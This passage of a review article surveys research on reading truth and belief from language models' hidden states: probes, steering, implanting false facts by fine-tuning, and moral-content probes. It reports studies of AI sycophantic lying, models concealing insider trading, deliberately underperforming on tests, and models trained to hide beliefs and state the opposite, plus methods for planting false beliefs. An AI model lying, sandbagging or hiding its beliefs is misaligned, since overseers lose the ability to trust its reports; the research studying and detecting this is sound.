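| Counting for two countries, six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston. | Also emerges late |
| One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Strong, but only in later layers |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Emerges late; classes overlap heavily |
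| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | Emerges late; classes overlap heavily |

In layers 4 to 10, the probe trained on single facts was almost perfect on affirmative statements but had an AUROC near 0 on their negations. Testing only affirmative statements would have hidden this failure. In the middle layers, the same training procedure produced probes that worked on both.

Poulis and colleagues traced this change to the two directions that Bürger and colleagues had found. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction (t_P) explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction (t_G) about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more than the polarity-dependent one. This matches the formula above, which implies that probes get negations backwards while t_P dominates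 and get them right once t_G does. The two-dimensional picture therefore seems to describe one stage of the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how models represent truth. Some of the differences Bao and colleagues found between models may likewise arise because the models had reached different stages of processing by the chosen layer.

### Counting, arithmetic and instructions

Facts about cities become readable early, probably because the model only has to recall them. Arithmetic takes longer because the model has to work out the result before comparing it with the stated one. Counting behaves like recall when the list has two cities, since the model can check whether both are in France without counting. The probe's score drops with three cities and falls only a little further with four or five.

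Probes also transferred badly from easy tasks to harder ones. On five-city counting, a probe trained on two-city counting had an AUROC of 0.57, while one trained on five-city counting reached 0.82. The hidden states thus contained information about the right answer that the probe trained on the easier task did not detect. In arithmetic, probes trained on problems with two operations scored below 0.65 on problems with three.

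A simpler possible explanation for the low scores on the hardest tasks is that the models couldn't answer the questions, which Poulis and colleagues didn't check. A model that reads "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" has to evaluate it without writing down any intermediate steps. If it can't, its hidden state doesn't encode whether the equation is true, so a probe can't find that information there. The harder statements in this set are also longer, and length itself might affect the probes.

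The wording of the prompt also mattered. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the truth directions under the two prompts were almost at right angles. Arithmetic probes transferred better to facts when the prompt included an instruction to judge correctness. The mean AUROC of probes trained on one operation rose from 0.96 to 1.0, and probes trained on two operations, which had transferred weakly, reached 0.96. In the Gemma models, the clearest improvement was instead in transfer from counting to simple facts.

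Control prompts helped narrow down the cause. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop changed little. Replacing the question with "Green table running bright" or "Read the following sentence" shifted the directions less and didn't improve transfer. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but dropped the word "Answer", the directions were close to those for bare statements. The effect therefore seems to depend on both a question about correctness and a cue to reply. One possible reason is that the hidden states then partly encode the coming yes or no, which the probe picks up. Poulis and colleagues can't confirm this, because they didn't examine what the models would have replied.

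### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied the kind of truth instead of the difficulty. They used statements true by definition ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical facts, logical truths, facts within fiction ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical verdicts. For all but the ethical verdicts, they had the language model Gemini 3 Pro write the statements and their false counterparts, then removed poor ones by hand. The main model they probed was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and they averaged its hidden states over its reply.

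Probes trained and tested on the same kind of truth had AUROCs above 0.95, and a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. The fictional statements show that the probes didn't simply track agreement with the real world, since Peter Pan can fly only in the story.

Each ethical example consists of a short description of an act, such as telling a jury the correct information, followed by the verdict "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". A probe trained only on geometry and geography could tell which verdict fitted the act. The model therefore seems to represent a mismatch between an act and a verdict similarly to one between Paris and Germany. But the labels come from cases on which nearly everyone agrees, so the result doesn't show whether the probe's direction would follow moral truth or popular opinion where the two differ. Error theorists hold that there are no moral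 truths, and on their view the direction must be following something else.

Ying and colleagues then tested sycophantic lies. They asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then asked them again with an invented biography of an expert who favoured a particular option. They labelled a response a lie when the model dropped its original answer for the expert's. In the matched honest cases, the expert favoured the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement. The model switched to the expert's answer on 8.5% of questions, and did so less often when it had been confident.

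The examples in a second set begin with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues labelled false statements here as honest and true ones as lies, because the user expects falsehoods. They call this expectation-inverted lying. With these labels, a probe that perfectly detected literal truth would have an AUROC of 0, while one that perfectly detected whether statements matched the user's expectations would have an AUROC of 1.

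Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on both sets. They barely distinguished sycophantic from honest answers, and their scores on the inverted set matched neither literal truth nor the user's expectation. A probe trained on the inverted set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, which is below the chance level of 0.5, as one would expect if it had partly learned to detect literal falsehood. Transfer was mixed on three earlier tests of dishonesty, in which the model concealed insider trading, deliberately underperformed on a test, or lied while playing a role.

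A single probe trained on all the sets together did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists, even though probes trained on one set often miss it. They propose that models have truth directions at every level of generality, from ones that work for all kinds of statements to ones that work for only one kind.

The joint probe's success is hard to interpret. To score well everywhere, it has to accept "Paris is in France" as an ordinary statement but reject it after the instruction to play a dishonest person. It therefore doesn't measure literal truth, and may measure something closer to whether a reply is the one the situation calls for. It is also debatable whether an actor who plays a liar and says something true has lied. Since the probe's test items come from the same sets as its training items, the result doesn't show that it would catch a new kind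 of lie. Ying and colleagues warn that new forms of deception may escape even broadly trained detectors.

### Comparing directions

Researchers often compare two probes by the ordinary cosine between their weight vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Ying and colleagues found that this cosine was near zero for most pairs of sets, including pairs with excellent transfer. A probe trained on definitions, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. They therefore used a version weighted by how the hidden states vary:

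cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test set. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same test items. Probes with nearly opposite weight vectors can give scores that are almost perfectly correlated. For example, the weight vectors (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of −0.92. If the first number in the hidden states has a variance of 100 and the second has a variance of 0.01, the second hardly affects the scores, and the weighted cosine is 0.995. Real hidden states also vary much more in some directions than in others. In Llama-3.3-70B they have 8,192 numbers, but nearly all the variation in these data lay along fewer than 100 directions.

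The weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98), against 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is less surprising given that the weighted cosine can be read as a correlation between two probes' scores. A probe trained on the same kind of statement as the test set classifies it almost perfectly, so another probe whose scores correlate with it will also do well. Training that first probe requires labels, so the measure can't predict performance on a kind of lie that nobody has yet labelled. It is mainly useful for correcting studies that took a low ordinary cosine as proof of separate truth directions. Poulis and colleagues also used the ordinary cosine to compare prompts and layers, so some of the differences in direction they report may not matter, though their transfer scores don't have this problem.

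Post-training appears to move models' representations of sycophantic lies away from those of other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues trained probes on the four non-ethical kinds of truth and tested them on sycophancy. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the post-trained versions. Qwen models showed the same pattern only when the researchers restricted the probe's weights more strongly. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may explain why post-trained models are more sycophantic, but they found only a correlation. Even in base models, the probes transferred too weakly to detect sycophantic lies reliably.

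### Removing and adding directions

If a model has truth directions that differ in generality, researchers should be able to remove some and leave others. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the sets, deleted its direction from the hidden states, trained a new probe on what remained and repeated the process. Five successive directions worked across all the sets. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. After deleting the shared directions, they could still train probes that were accurate on one set and close to chance on the rest.

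In another test, they erased everything a linear probe could use to recognise one kind of truth. Probes for the other kinds still worked on the kind they were trained on, but stopped transferring to some sets of statements and not others. A statistical model of these losses gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six sets. On this evidence, the truth signal consists of overlapping directions, and a probe trained on one kind of statement picks up several of them.

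None of these tests shows that the model uses the directions. To test this, Ying and colleagues steered the smaller Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how steering changed the log ratio of their probabilities. Directions specific to one set raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average, making the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. The specific directions had the largest effect where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and almost none where it favoured the wrong one.

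The general direction may have failed because it mixed factual truth with sycophancy, which is irrelevant to a plain factual question. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. Ying and colleagues also suggest that a probe can construct a general direction by adding specific ones together, even if only the specific ones affect the output. The general direction could then still help with monitoring but would fail Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use. The effects are too small to settle the matter, since the interventions changed the model's confidence but didn't reliably change its answers.

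### What a high score can and can't show

Bao and colleagues tested whether probes create the difference they find between true and false statements. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, probes on statements about animals had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58. With the trained weights, all four kinds of probe scored 1.0. The model must therefore have acquired the difference in training.

The model may still have learned a surface feature of the sentences rather than truth. Polarity is the best-documented example, but Vicidomini found another, the last word, by comparing pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". If the sentences end in a full stop, the probe reads the same token in both. Without the full stop, it reads "star" or "planet" and can respond to the word itself. In this second case, the average AUROC across six models was already 0.534 before the first layer.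 A single direction also did nearly as well as a probe on the whole hidden state, which made truth look simpler than it was.

Truth is harder to separate from what people usually write or believe. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their probes probably capture the overlap between widely accepted beliefs and facts. Negated statements help, because true sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia" are rare in ordinary text. A probe that ranks them above "The city of Paris is not in France" isn't just measuring how common a sentence is, but it could still be tracking what most people would say if asked. The user's expectations are another confound, because a model normally meets them by telling the truth. Ying and colleagues could separate truth from the user's expectations only by creating an artificial situation.

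Narrow test sets hide both problems, and easy facts also make the signal look stronger than it is elsewhere. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini's single direction had an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts that the model could reproduce, but 0.792 on 250 pairs from a dataset with many obscure facts. The model correctly completed only 32% of a sample from that dataset. This fits the idea that such probes detect what a model has learned rather than truth itself, and it means they are weakest on obscure facts, where users most need help.

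Some transfer results are more encouraging. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements and tested them on exam and trivia questions, again with Llama-3.1-8B. The dataset supplied one correct and one wrong answer to each exam question, and the model generated the trivia answers. The probes did better than chance on both, and on the exam questions they did better than probes trained on those questions. The model answered 55% of the trivia questions correctly. The probe accepted 80% of the model's answers, and 64% of those were correct.

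### How far the 2026 studies agree, and what happens in larger models

Poulis et al. and Ying et al. agree that simple truths are easy to read from hidden states and that a probe that works on one kind of statement may fail on another. The probes in Ying et al. transferred easily between the five kinds of truth but failed when the user's beliefs or instructions conflicted with the facts. Poulis et al. incorrectly describe that study as finding that the kind of truth limits transfer.

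Poulis and colleagues treat failed transfer as evidence against a universal truth direction. Ying and colleagues object to this kind of inference because a suitable direction may exist even if a probe's training set doesn't reveal it. The objection is somewhat plausible for five-city counting, where a probe trained on that task scored 0.82. Poulis and colleagues trained each probe on a single task, so nobody knows whether a probe trained on several tasks together would match that score. The objection is less plausible for three-step arithmetic. Under one of the prompts that asked for a judgement, even a probe trained on that task reached only 0.59, and a shared direction can't do better than the best linear probe for the task. Ying and colleagues used mostly simple statements and one layer per model, so their results provide little evidence about truths that a model has to compute.

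All these experiments used open models, because researchers need access to the hidden states. Poulis and colleagues studied models with 2 to 9 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), and the largest model in either Bao and colleagues' or Ying and colleagues' study had 70 billion. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) studied 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters and compared four lie detectors: two probes, one detector that used the probabilities the model gives to its words, and a judge that reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers. When a prompt induced the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, which fits the trend Bao and colleagues reported.

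Both probes and the probability-based detector did much worse on 13 models that Cooney had trained to hold hidden beliefs and state the opposite. Only the judge remained strong, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. Part of its advantage came from the study's design. Cooney had used the models' written reasoning to verify their beliefs, which favoured beliefs that a reader of the reasoning could detect. Greater capability therefore seems to make prompted lies easier to detect, but not lies that come from training. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

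## Experiments that alter or build a representation of truth

A probe can read truth from a hidden state even if the model doesn't use that information, so researchers intervene to test whether it does. If pushing a hidden state along one direction changes the model's answer, and an equal push in other directions doesn't, that direction affects what the model writes. Researchers can also change what a model learns, by training a small model on text they control or by teaching an existing model something false.

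### Making a model accept false statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran the founding experiment on two early Meta models, LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-2-13B. They wrote simple, uncontroversial statements: 1,496 about the locations of cities, 354 about the meanings of Spanish words, and 1,980 each of the forms "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". They added negated versions of the first two sets. As a control, they collected 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text that ended in either the token LLaMA-13B rated most likely or the one it rated 100th. Likely text can be false, as when the model's top prediction after "China is not a country in" was "Asia".

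Their main probe is the difference between two averages,

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the average hidden state of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones. A logistic probe can point elsewhere. Suppose that being true moves a hidden state by (2, 0), while sentence length moves it back and forth along (1, 1). A logistic probe would choose weights close to (1, −1), which cancel the effect of length and so separate the statements best. The difference of averages is (2, 0), the change that truth itself makes, and that is the better vector to add in an intervention. Both kinds of probe transferred well between some topics. When Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on comparisons of numbers, the probes were at least 92% accurate on Spanish words.

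To find out where to intervene, Marks and Tegmark gave the model several Spanish translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'floor'. This statement is:". They then replaced its hidden states, one at a time, with those from the same prompt with "one" in place of "floor". Three groups of replacements made the model more likely to answer TRUE. These were at the changed word, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Marks and Tegmark suspected that the model stores the statement's truth value in the second group, which was in layers 7 to 13 of LLaMA-13B. They added θ to the states in this group when the statement was false, and subtracted it when the statement was true.

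They measured the result by D, the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. For false statements,

effect = (D after the intervention − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. For true statements, an effect of 1 means that the model called them false as confidently as it does false ones. All the test statements were about Spanish words.

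| Source of the direction | LLaMA-13B, false to true | LLaMA-13B, true to false | LLaMA-2-13B, false to true | LLaMA-2-13B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic probe | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Cities and their negations, logistic probe | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Cities, difference of averages | 0.72 | 1.28 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Cities and their negations, difference of averages | 0.95 | 1.41 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
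| Cities and their negations, contrast-consistent search | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Likely and unlikely text, logistic probe | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of averages | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

The strongest intervention shifted LLaMA-13B's average response to true statements about Spanish vocabulary from a 77% probability of TRUE to a 92% probability of FALSE. Marks and Tegmark had computed the direction used in the intervention from sentences about cities, so this result is hard to explain if the direction only encodes which city and country names go together.

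The control is less reassuring than Marks and Tegmark suggest. They stress that directions from likely text had much smaller effects, and this is clearly true for the logistic probe. But the difference-of-averages direction for likely text had an effect of about 0.6, more than the logistic direction for cities in every column. The likely text contained no factual claims, so part of what changes the verdict may be a representation of the wording as normal or expected. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that their simple statements can't separate truth from what people commonly believe.

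### Steering written answers

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) steered models as they wrote their own answers. Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. They trained one probe for each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention step, and the best probe distinguished true answers from false ones with 83.3% accuracy. LLaMA-7B wrote true answers far less often. Li and colleagues put the gap at 40 percentage points and took it as a sign that the model "knows" more than it says. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because a probe can be right about half the time by guessing, while a model that has to write an answer has no such advantage.

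They picked the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and, at every token, replaced each head's output with

output + α·σ·θ

Here θ points from the average false answer to the average true one, σ is the typical spread of the outputs along θ, and α, set to 15, is the strength of the push. The table gives percentages before and after steering, except in the last column, which gives the loss. A higher loss means the model predicts ordinary web text less well. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B trained further to follow instructions.

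| Model | True and informative | True | Multiple choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 → 43.5 | 31.6 → 49.1 | 25.7 → 25.9 | 2.16 → 2.48 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 → 65.1 | 32.7 → 66.6 | 27.8 → 31.9 | 2.56 → 2.92 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 → 74.0 | 55.6 → 88.6 | 33.3 → 38.9 | 2.63 → 3.36 |

The gains depended on the direction. In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, steering along the difference of averages raised the combined score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while a random direction raised it only to 31.2%. Steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, and stronger steering made LLaMA-7B answer "I have no comment" more often, which TruthfulQA counts as true but uninformative. Dividing the first column by the second gives the share of informative answers, which fell from about 93% to 84% for Vicuna but barely changed for Alpaca, so evasion can't explain Alpaca's improvement. On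 LLaMA-7B, putting some example questions and answers in the prompt worked better than steering, with a combined score of 49.5%.

Li and colleagues then applied the same directions from TruthfulQA, unadjusted, to other tests. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on questions people had typed into Google, from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on exam questions.

Later steering work has been more cautious. In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticise existing methods for using simplistic cues to choose which components to steer, which can have unintended effects. Choosing heads by probe accuracy is open to this criticism, since a head can contain information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. Ying and colleagues' steering had very small effects, which suggests that the early gains don't carry over to plain factual questions in newer models.

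### Belief, style or a preferred answer

Steering could change a model's answers without changing what it represents as true. Marks and Tegmark measured the choice between the words TRUE and FALSE, so a direction that only made the word TRUE more likely would have scored well. They intervened at the end of the statement rather than where the answer forms, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the labelled examples earlier in the prompt already indicate that a verdict will follow. A stronger test would be to ask the model whether the statement is false, since a change of belief and a preference for TRUE or "yes" would then produce opposite answers. Another would be to have the model use the supposed fact, for instance by translating a sentence that contains "uno".

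The greater worry about Li and colleagues' result is that steering may have changed the style of the model's answers. True answers in TruthfulQA tend to reject a misconception or decline to comment, so the average true answer differs from the average false one in tone as well as content. Steering towards the average true answer could make a model more guarded on every topic, and a guarded answer is usually right on questions built around misconceptions. The multiple-choice scores support this suspicion. In that test, the model writes nothing, and the experimenters check whether it gives a true answer the highest probability. After steering, LLaMA-7B wrote true answers 17.5 percentage points more often, but its multiple-choice score rose by only 0.2 points, or 3.1 points when Li and colleagues used more questions to find the direction.

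Style probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Alpaca and Vicuna gained 4 to 6 points on multiple choice, where a guarded tone wouldn't obviously help a model choose the right answer. A multiple-choice score also doesn't reflect cases where a true answer becomes more probable but still ranks second.

### A small model that learns to track truth

These experiments don't explain why training on text would produce a truth direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that one arises because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who has written that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore better predict the next one.

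The experiment tested the idea on artificial sequences of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct; otherwise, both are random. The sequences contain no cues of style or vocabulary that could reveal which ones are false.

We can calculate the benefit of tracking truth in a small example. Half the sequences are true, and each false sequence draws its attributes at random from 100 wrong ones. (Ravfogel and colleagues draw from all attributes, including the right one, which makes little difference when there are many attributes.) A model's loss on a token, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it gave that token. We assume that the model has memorised every capital and must predict the last word.

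| | Ignores whether the first pair is true | Uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Tokyo" after "France Paris Japan" | 0.5 | 1 |
| Probability of each wrong attribute after "France Rome Japan" | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Loss on true sequences | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Loss on false sequences | 7.64 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Average loss | 4.32 bits | 3.32 bits |

Using the first pair saves exactly one bit. With many attributes, the saving for any ρ is

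H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

which is largest at ρ = 0.5. If 99% of sequences are true, it is only 0.08 bits.

The model that learned from these sequences had a single attention layer, followed by normalisation, a step that rescales each vector to a fixed length. For a simplified version, Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how such a model detects a false pair. Attention subtracts the subject and the attribute that the model has read, and adds what its memory associates with each. For "France Paris", this gives

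−France + France + Paris − Paris = 0

while for "France Rome" it gives

−France + Italy + Paris − Rome

If each word is a vector of length 1 at right angles to the others, this second sum has length 2. Suppose the hidden state also contains a prediction of "Tokyo" with length 1. After the true pair, the whole vector has length 1, so normalisation leaves the prediction at full strength. After the false pair, the vector has length √(1 + 4), about 2.24, so rescaling it to length 1 shrinks the prediction to 0.45. The model thus becomes less confident in its memory when the text has just contradicted it. Anything else that all sequences share, such as a component that marks position, shrinks in the same way, and a linear probe can detect the difference. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that without normalisation no linear probe could separate true from false at the first attribute.

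When the researchers trained all parts of a one-layer model, with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, learning had two phases. Within 1,000 batches of examples, the model had memorised the facts and correctly predicted over 99% of the attributes in true sequences. It predicted the correct attribute just as confidently in false ones. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, a linear probe could suddenly separate true from false sequences. At about the same time, the model began to lower its confidence after a false pair. This brings only a tiny reduction in loss, which may be one reason for the delay. When ρ = 1, the model never saw a false sequence, and no truth signal appeared. Transformers with 2 to 9 layers went through the same phases when trained on short English sentences about facts, which again paired true with true and false with false.

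Ravfogel and colleagues then had Llama-3-8B, which they had not trained, complete sentences about the languages people speak. The correct answer was 4.55 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the average true and false states at layer 11 tended to raise its probability again, even with the false sentences still in the prompt. This fits the hypothesis, but it also suggests that the direction may represent only how reliable the surrounding text is, and so how far the model should rely on what it has memorised, rather than whether the model accepts a particular claim.

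The evidence that ordinary text has the required pattern is weaker. In 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled certainly false about twice as often as chance predicts. Such labels normally record whether an event took place according to the article, so a truthful report that two meetings did not happen counts as two false mentions. These labels can therefore cluster in an article that contains no false assertions.

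In the artificial data, the true attribute is the one that most often follows the subject. If most sequences paired Australia with Sydney, the same mechanism would flag Canberra as the error. The toy model can only detect that one text disagrees with the rest. That ability is enough to refute the claim that a text predictor can't be sensitive to truth in any way, but it also shows how such sensitivity could fail when a mistake is widespread.

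### Teaching models false facts

Researchers can teach a model something false to test whether a probe follows truth or the model's own view. The usual method is synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that assume a false claim is true, and researchers then train another model further on them.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to implant 24 false claims in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one at a time. For each claim, they used 40,000 such documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible recent events to the assertion that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For comparison, they put the claim in a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), choosing the most convincing of 20 versions. As a second comparison,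 they edited the stored fact directly in the model's weights.

The first test was whether the model used the false claim in its reasoning. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write software for a smart oven, discuss safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted models and models trained on documents applied most of the false claims in tasks like these, but direct editing mostly failed.

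To test the two successful methods under pressure, Slocum and colleagues told the models that their training had included something false, asked them to find errors in a passage that stated the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns. The prompted models often gave the claim up, while the models trained on documents usually kept it unless it contradicted basic knowledge. In a further experiment, letting Qwen3-32B reason for longer, up to 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference. The beliefs weren't always consistent. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could pick it out as an error when asked to criticise a text.

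Slocum and colleagues also trained a truth probe on general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted claims. For most of them, it classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false, so it was tracking something closer to the model's view than to the truth. But it gave similar readings for the prompted models, which readily abandoned the claim in an argument. A reading of "true" can therefore reflect the current prompt, and doesn't show that a model will keep to the claim in an argument.

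In a stricter test on Llama-3.1-8B, Slocum and colleagues looked for any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims, added 20 facts they had not implanted, trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probe caught most of the falsehoods but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. The researchers warn that a probe's ability to distinguish a claim from real knowledge doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claim. For example, their synthetic documents contained unusually many words for surprise, and the probe seems to have relied on them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) likewise reports that models trained this way have hidden states biased towards the implanted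 material. The bias shrinks when researchers use fewer documents or mix in unrelated text.

A real change of belief should also spread to related claims and leave unrelated ones alone. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used truth probes to check this. In a 3-billion-parameter model, related beliefs moved in the expected direction, but unrelated beliefs moved too. In an 8-billion-parameter model, unrelated beliefs were more stable, but related ones didn't always update.

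The method can also make models believe claims that the training documents reject. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that explicitly described a claim as false, and the models came to treat it as true. This happened in every model they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, and also with claims labelled as fiction. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100-metre gold in 2024. According to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the models predicted that Sheeran would easily beat an amateur who runs the distance in 12 seconds. Even when the documents gave the correct fact, such as the real winner's name, the average belief rate across six such claims was 39.9%. The models reasoned from the claim much as a believer would, but they had acquired it despite the documents'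 warnings that it was false. Shanahan's requirement that a believer revise its views in the light of evidence is therefore a separate test, and these models did badly on it.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a model believe false facts without a separate training run for each one. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact inside a special tag. They then put new facts in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this belief rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. When users pushed back, the model gave up its claims more easily than models trained on documents about a single fact.

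They also translated hidden states from the middle layers into words and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false fact, but in the trained model, false facts in the tag gave much the same results as true ones. It is still unclear whether to call this belief, since a model that accepts a claim only while it is in the prompt could be role-playing consistently. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag, which improved some scores. They caution that training against one of their own measures makes such results harder to trust.

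### How far these states meet the conditions for belief

Of Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions, these experiments test accuracy least. The implanted claims are false by design, and the toy model's standard of truth is frequency in its training data. The evidence on coherence is mixed, as the law of gravity example and the uneven spread to related beliefs show. The best evidence for uniformity is that Marks and Tegmark's direction carried over from statements about cities to statements about Spanish words, but both topics consist of simple, settled facts.

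The condition of use has the strongest support, which comes from steering and from training models on false claims. Steering isolates a direction, but researchers have mostly tested its effects on narrow tasks, such as choosing between two words. Implanted claims affect the software, budgets and arguments a model writes, as beliefs should, but the training that implants them changes a great many weights at once and doesn't reveal which internal state is responsible. An experiment could combine the two methods by reversing the truth direction for the claim about cakes in a model trained on the false documents, then checking whether the oven software it writes goes back to 350°F while its other answers stay the same.

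## Probing and intervention studies of moral content

Researchers look for moral content inside language models with the same probes, directions and interventions that they use for truth. They have no answer key for moral questions, so they label their examples using people's judgements. In an early study (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2022), Schramowski and colleagues described a "moral direction" in the vectors that models compute for text. Chenxiao Yu and colleagues, who summarise the study briefly in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, say that these vectors organise moral judgements in a way that fits people's views of right and wrong.

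Robbing a blind man, betraying a friend and chewing with an open mouth could all lie towards the "wrong" end of a single direction, so that direction wouldn't show whether a model distinguishes cruelty from disloyalty, or either from bad manners. Three studies from 2026 test whether models make these distinctions.

### Looking for five kinds of moral concern

Two of the three studies use moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed. According to the theory, human moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns, each of which evolved in response to a different problem. Care is about suffering, fairness about cheating and exploitation, loyalty about betraying one's group, authority about respect for legitimate leaders and traditions, and sanctity about purity and disgust. Some versions add liberty. Care, fairness and liberty are called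 "individualizing" foundations because they protect individuals, and the other three are called "binding" foundations because they hold groups together. Other psychologists think that all moral judgement is based on perceived harm. Surveys often find evidence of several concerns, but these correlate with one another, and the division into two groups doesn't hold in every culture.

Yu and colleagues looked for the five main foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (seven base models and their post-trained versions). They started with one-sentence scenes that psychologists use to study the foundations, used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to expand the set to about 200 scenes per foundation, and had human experts review the results. For each foundation and layer, they computed a vector by subtracting the average hidden state for comparison scenes from the average for scenes of that foundation,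 as Marks and Tegmark had done for truth.

The comparison scenes came either from the other foundations or from a sixth category, breaches of social convention. Subtracting the average for breaches of convention removes whatever they share with moral wrongs, such as the fact that somebody is misbehaving.

Yu and colleagues tested the vectors on ordinary writing by running Reddit posts through the models and measuring how far each post's hidden state lay along each vector. Human readers had labelled the posts by foundation, and none of the posts had been used to build the vectors. The distance in the table is the average amount one group's scores would have to move to match the other's, divided by the typical spread within a group.

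| Base models, best layer | Distance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest model, mean of five foundations | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Authority, the strongest foundation, median of seven models | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Loyalty, the weakest foundation, median of seven models | 0.24 | 0.56 |

The distance ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 across all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, so the signal is consistent but weak. For authority, a labelled post outscores a comparison post only 61% of the time, even though the researchers chose the layer with the widest separation. Reddit posts are messy and readers don't always agree on labels, so scores near 1 are unlikely. The paper also calls the comparison posts social-norm posts in some places and non-moral posts in others, so it is unclear what they contain. If they simply lack moral content, the Reddit test doesn't show that the vectors separate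 morality from convention in ordinary writing.

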